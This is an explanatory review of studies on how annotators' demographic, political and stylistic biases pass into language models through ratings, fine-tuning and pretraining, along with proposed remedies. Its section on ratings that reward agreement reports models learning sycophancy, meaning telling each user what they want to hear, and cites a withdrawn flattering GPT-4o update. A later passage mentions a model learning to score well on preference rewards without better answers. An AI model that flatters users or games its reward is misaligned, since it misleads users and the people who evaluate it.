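The closest existing test is in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), where 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated a language model's replies to prompts about gender. Each person rated five replies for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred reply in a pair. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies, and its scores agreed with human experts' judgements 85% of the time.

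| Groups | Difference in ratings | Difference between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated replies as 18% less toxic | Women's models scored 0.035 lower on toxicity |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated replies as 27% more emotionally aware | Liberals' models scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness |
| White and Black raters | Black raters rated replies as 44% more emotionally aware | White raters' models scored 0.046 higher on emotional awareness |

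The models differ by about 3 to 5 percentage points. These differences are small but unlikely to be due to chance (p ≤ 0.01 for each). In every row, the group that judged the replies more favourably produced the model with the worse score. This may be because raters who find fewer faults provide less training signal for avoiding them.

The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini gave all of them, and if it rates emotional awareness more as liberal raters do, it will give higher scores to the models trained on their ratings. Having members of both groups score the models would show whether each group prefers the models trained on its own ratings.

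The experiment is also not an ideal test because the two groups did not rate exactly the same replies. Each reply had about three raters on average, so many probably had none from one of the groups. Raters also disagreed a lot within their own groups, with agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) of only 0.33 to 0.44. A developer who knows that a rater is conservative can therefore predict fairly little about how that person will rate a particular reply.

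*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) supposes that a model has perfectly learned one group's ratings of arguments, then compares those ratings with another group's. On one dataset, experts' ratings followed the same general trend as online workers' ratings, but novices' ratings were almost useless for predicting either. The paper didn't train a model, and a real one wouldn't copy a group so exactly, so the comparison shows only how far a model could diverge from the people it serves.

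### Learning the annotator instead of the task

A model can also learn an annotator's writing habits. Suppose an annotator writes thousands of multiple-choice questions and usually makes the right answer the longest. A model trained on those questions can learn to choose the longest answer, and it will seem to understand the subject if the test questions come from the same annotator.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether annotators' biases reach a model's behaviour, using three datasets written by online workers. They first gave the model BERT the identity of each example's author as an extra input.

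| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets when the model was told who wrote each example, even though this shouldn't help it answer a science question. The rise on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. The model could often identify the author from the text alone. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA, and the model recognised that person's questions with an F1 score of 0.8.

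Geva and colleagues then tested the model on annotators who had written none of its training examples. On OpenBookQA, they held out five sets of less prolific annotators, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. Results on the other two datasets were mixed, and the model was more accurate on some held-out sets than on the random ones.

To check whether an annotator's questions were simply hard, the researchers held out each of the most prolific annotators in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data, removing other examples to keep its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, these examples should make little difference. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had been missing something particular to the annotator. In MNLI, accuracy barely changed. The researchers conclude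 that annotator bias is evident in two of the three datasets.

Malaviya and colleagues tested whether models do worse when trained on data from annotators who take shortcuts. They scored workers on six signs of low effort, such as copying from the passage, and gave them a combined score. For each of these seven measures, they compared models trained on questions from the highest-scoring third of workers with models trained on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. The models trained on questions from shortcut-prone workers did worse for six of the seven measures, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points.

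Part of this gap may come from the tests. Each model answered the questions left out of its training set, so a model trained on the shortcut-prone workers faced questions from the more careful ones, which were probably harder. When the researchers chose the training workers at random, testing on new workers lowered the score by less than 1 point, and in two comparisons the score was higher. The large drops Geva and colleagues found on OpenBookQA are therefore not a general rule.

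The shortcuts did affect the questions. A model that never saw the passages answered 42% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Models given only part of the input also did better on questions from workers who tended to take shortcuts. People who correct reasoning steps also write free text, often about similar errors, so a model could probably learn their stock phrases in the same way.

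### Whose reasons do models share?

Two people can choose the same label for different reasons. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) asked 744 people to label short texts and mark the words that justified their choice. The participants were Black, Latino or white, and either under 36 or over 37, which made six groups. The researchers then used two saliency methods to estimate which words influenced the predictions of 16 models, and compared these with the words each group had marked on texts where all six groups agreed on the label.

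On reviews, the models' words generally matched those of older annotators better than those of younger ones, and white annotators also tended to be among the best matched. The overlap was low for everyone, averaging 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the best- and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054 on average. On common-sense questions, the groups differed little. Larger models usually labelled the texts more accurately but matched people's reasons less well.

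A model that matched a group's labels did not necessarily match the group's reasons for them. A developer who checks only whether a model is equally accurate for everyone could miss this.

However, the study shows only that the models' reasons match those of annotators, not that the annotators' biases passed to the models, because nobody trained the models on these groups' reasons. The match could come from the models' pretraining text or from the people who labelled the original datasets. White annotators' reasons were also closer on average to those of the other groups, so a model whose reasons fell between those of all six groups would tend to match White annotators best.

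### Ratings that reward agreement

Raters on opposite sides of an issue can also teach a model the same preference. Suppose one user believes that lockdowns saved lives and another believes they were pointless, and each prefers replies that agree with them. A model trained on both users' ratings learns to agree with whoever is asking, which researchers call sycophancy, and learns nothing consistent about lockdowns. Balancing the panel politically would not prevent this, because raters on both sides reward it.

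*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement with a user's stated views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Training a model on such preferences increased some forms of sycophancy. But the model was already somewhat sycophantic before this training, so the preferences were not the only cause.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. It later said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and no controlled test confirmed it. Sycophancy also appears in work from 2026, including Hase and Potts's doughnut example, though that example doesn't show where the model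 learned to defer.

Some developers limit how long they train on preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, reports using preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final training stage. With more steps on these rewards, the model could learn to score well without giving better answers.

### How much comes from pretraining?

During pretraining, before any annotator corrects it, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of text from web pages and books. People wrote most of that text, so it contains human biases too.

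In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared the influence of pretraining with that of instruction data, the example requests and answers that developers use in fine-tuning. They measured 32 biases, mostly by asking a question with and without an irrelevant detail. For example, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, then asked again after adding "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" If the second answer is higher, the model shows anchoring.

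Researchers fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction data and, separately, on each other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. If biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar biases. If biases came from pretraining, the OLMo models should have similar biases whatever their instruction data.

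The results fit the second prediction better. The silhouette score measures how much closer models are to their own group than to the other, on a scale from −1 to 1. It was 0.104 when the researchers grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data, and 0.014 at random. Even 0.104 indicates only loose groups, so much of the variation had some other source. The researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

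It would be easy to conclude from this that fine-tuning hardly matters, but the original models suggest otherwise:

| Bias score | OLMo before fine-tuning | OLMo after | T5 before fine-tuning | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring certain outcomes too strongly | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgements of valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Letting beliefs affect judgements of invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

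Almost all the scores were near zero before fine-tuning and much larger afterwards. For the first two biases, OLMo and T5 moved in opposite directions, and most copies kept their direction when the researchers swapped the instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning then brings out. If so, changing the annotators might do little to reverse a bias, but fine-tuning would still affect how strongly it appears.

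The study compared two large instruction datasets rather than two groups of annotators. Its two models differed in design and size as well as pretraining text, which may have made the effect of pretraining look larger. In the test with Groups A and B, both copies start from the same pretrained model, so pretraining can't explain a difference between them. Pretraining can be the larger influence overall while annotators still make a measurable difference, as they did in the experiment by Ali and colleagues.

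Political opinions may also behave differently from biases such as anchoring. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) scored how closely models' opinions matched those of different groups, where 1 is a perfect match. An early OpenAI model, davinci, scored 0.792 for very conservative people and 0.777 for very liberal people. A later model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, text-davinci-003, scored 0.639 and 0.703 respectively. The later model matched both groups less closely, and the drop was larger for the very conservative group. Both models are old, and they differed in more than their annotators, so the comparison suggests that something after pretraining changed the opinions but doesn't show that raters caused it.

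### Can developers avoid human bias by avoiding annotators?

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that human-written reasoning introduces cognitive biases into models and limits them to human ways of solving problems. It adds that people's written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking that a model could learn from.

To avoid this, DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, without human examples of reasoning at that stage. A program rewarded the model only for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model began to write longer solutions, check its work and try alternatives, which suggests that developers don't need people to demonstrate these habits.

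R1-Zero may still have human biases. DeepSeek removed the annotators from one stage of training, but people had written most of what the model learned from. Its pretraining data consisted of web pages and e-books, including a great deal of mathematics and code with worked reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers by OpenAI's models, which had learned from their own annotators.

DeepSeek brought back some human guidance for R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 on thousands of examples with a more conversational, human style of thinking. Accuracy on AIME fell to 59.0% after this stage, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. After further training, R1 reached 79.8%, slightly above R1-Zero, so the human-style examples did not permanently limit its accuracy on this test.

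DeepSeek also trained R1 on helpfulness ratings, but these came from another of its models, DeepSeek-V3. V3 compared each pair of replies four times, in random order so that it would not simply favour the first one. Using a model to rate replies avoids tired or careless annotators, but the model may have its own biases, including some learned from people.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, provides a partial test of whether reasoning models are less biased. He gave seven models 30 management decisions covering six biases, each with and without a detail that should make no difference. The models chose from numbered options, and the bias score is

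s = k × (average option with the detail − average option without it) / (number of options − 1)

Here k is 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the model's choice moves in the direction people's choices usually do. For example, if a high number in the question moves a model's average choice from 5 to 7 on an 11-point scale, and people also move upwards, the score is 2/10 = 0.2.

Ignoring direction, the average score was 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.249 for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. That difference could easily be chance, so R1 was not clearly less biased. Across all the models, only anchoring went in the human direction. Four of the other five biases leaned the opposite way in every model, although the evidence for some of these is weak because each bias was tested with only five questions. If the models had simply copied human biases from annotators or the web, they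 would probably have leaned the human way more often.

This comparison can't show what happens without annotators, because both DeepSeek models had some human guidance. A better test would compare R1-Zero with a copy of the same pretrained model trained on human solutions to the same problems. A difference between them would suggest the human solutions mattered. If a bias appeared equally in both, it would more likely come from pretraining.

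DeepSeek's approach is also limited in practice by what a program can reliably check. A program can check the answer to a competition problem but can't reliably tell whether "Great, another lockdown" is sarcastic. DeepSeek acknowledges that it still uses human annotation for tasks without a dependable check. Annotators often have the most room to disagree on those same tasks.

### Remedies

Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test examples. Their results support this as a way to detect bias, since random test sets hid a drop of up to 23 points on OpenBookQA. But it doesn't remove the bias from the model, and it can miss biases that the annotators share. If the people who correct the training posts and those who correct the test posts all dislike lockdowns, the model will get a good score for having learned their view.

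Another option is to model annotators individually. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) describes a system that learns to predict each annotator's label, with no significant loss of accuracy. For the lockdown post, it might predict that three annotators would choose criticism and two would choose a joke. This keeps the disagreement visible, but a developer still has to decide which answer the model should give. The method also requires records of who chose what, which many datasets leave out.

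*Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes GroupAnno, a method that estimates each demographic group's bias and the true labels while training the model. If one group often calls harmless banter offensive, the method can give less weight to that judgement. This is reasonable when there is a true label to recover, but it risks treating one group's view as an error when both readings are defensible.

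Ali and colleagues tested simpler ways of dealing with disagreement. They trained models on toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how much the models' toxicity fell:

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each reply | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only ratings on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

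Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of replies, so requiring full agreement left very little data to train on. But the amount of data can't easily explain why averaging beat the majority vote, because both leave at most one rating per reply. With about three raters and five options, there may often have been no majority, whereas an average uses everyone's rating. These figures show that the models became less toxic according to GPT-4o-mini, but not that they represented the different groups more fairly.

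In the same study, the choice of raters changed the models, which is a good reason for developers to recruit a varied panel. The study did not test whether a mixed panel produces a model that each group would consider fair. Gautam and Srinath also recommend varied annotators, along with clear guidelines, training sessions and discussions to compare interpretations, but their paper is a review and doesn't measure how these steps affect a trained model.

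Written criteria help more with mistakes than with differences of judgement. Ali and colleagues gave every rater a definition of each quality, but raters still disagreed about most replies. Criteria can also replace many people's biases with those of whoever writes them. If the guidelines tell annotators to treat "Great" as sarcastic whenever a post mentions a lockdown, agreement will rise and the model will learn the rule consistently, whether or not the rule is right. To check for this, developers could have a supporter and an opponent of lockdowns each write guidelines, train a copy of the model on the labels from each set, and compare the copies on new posts.
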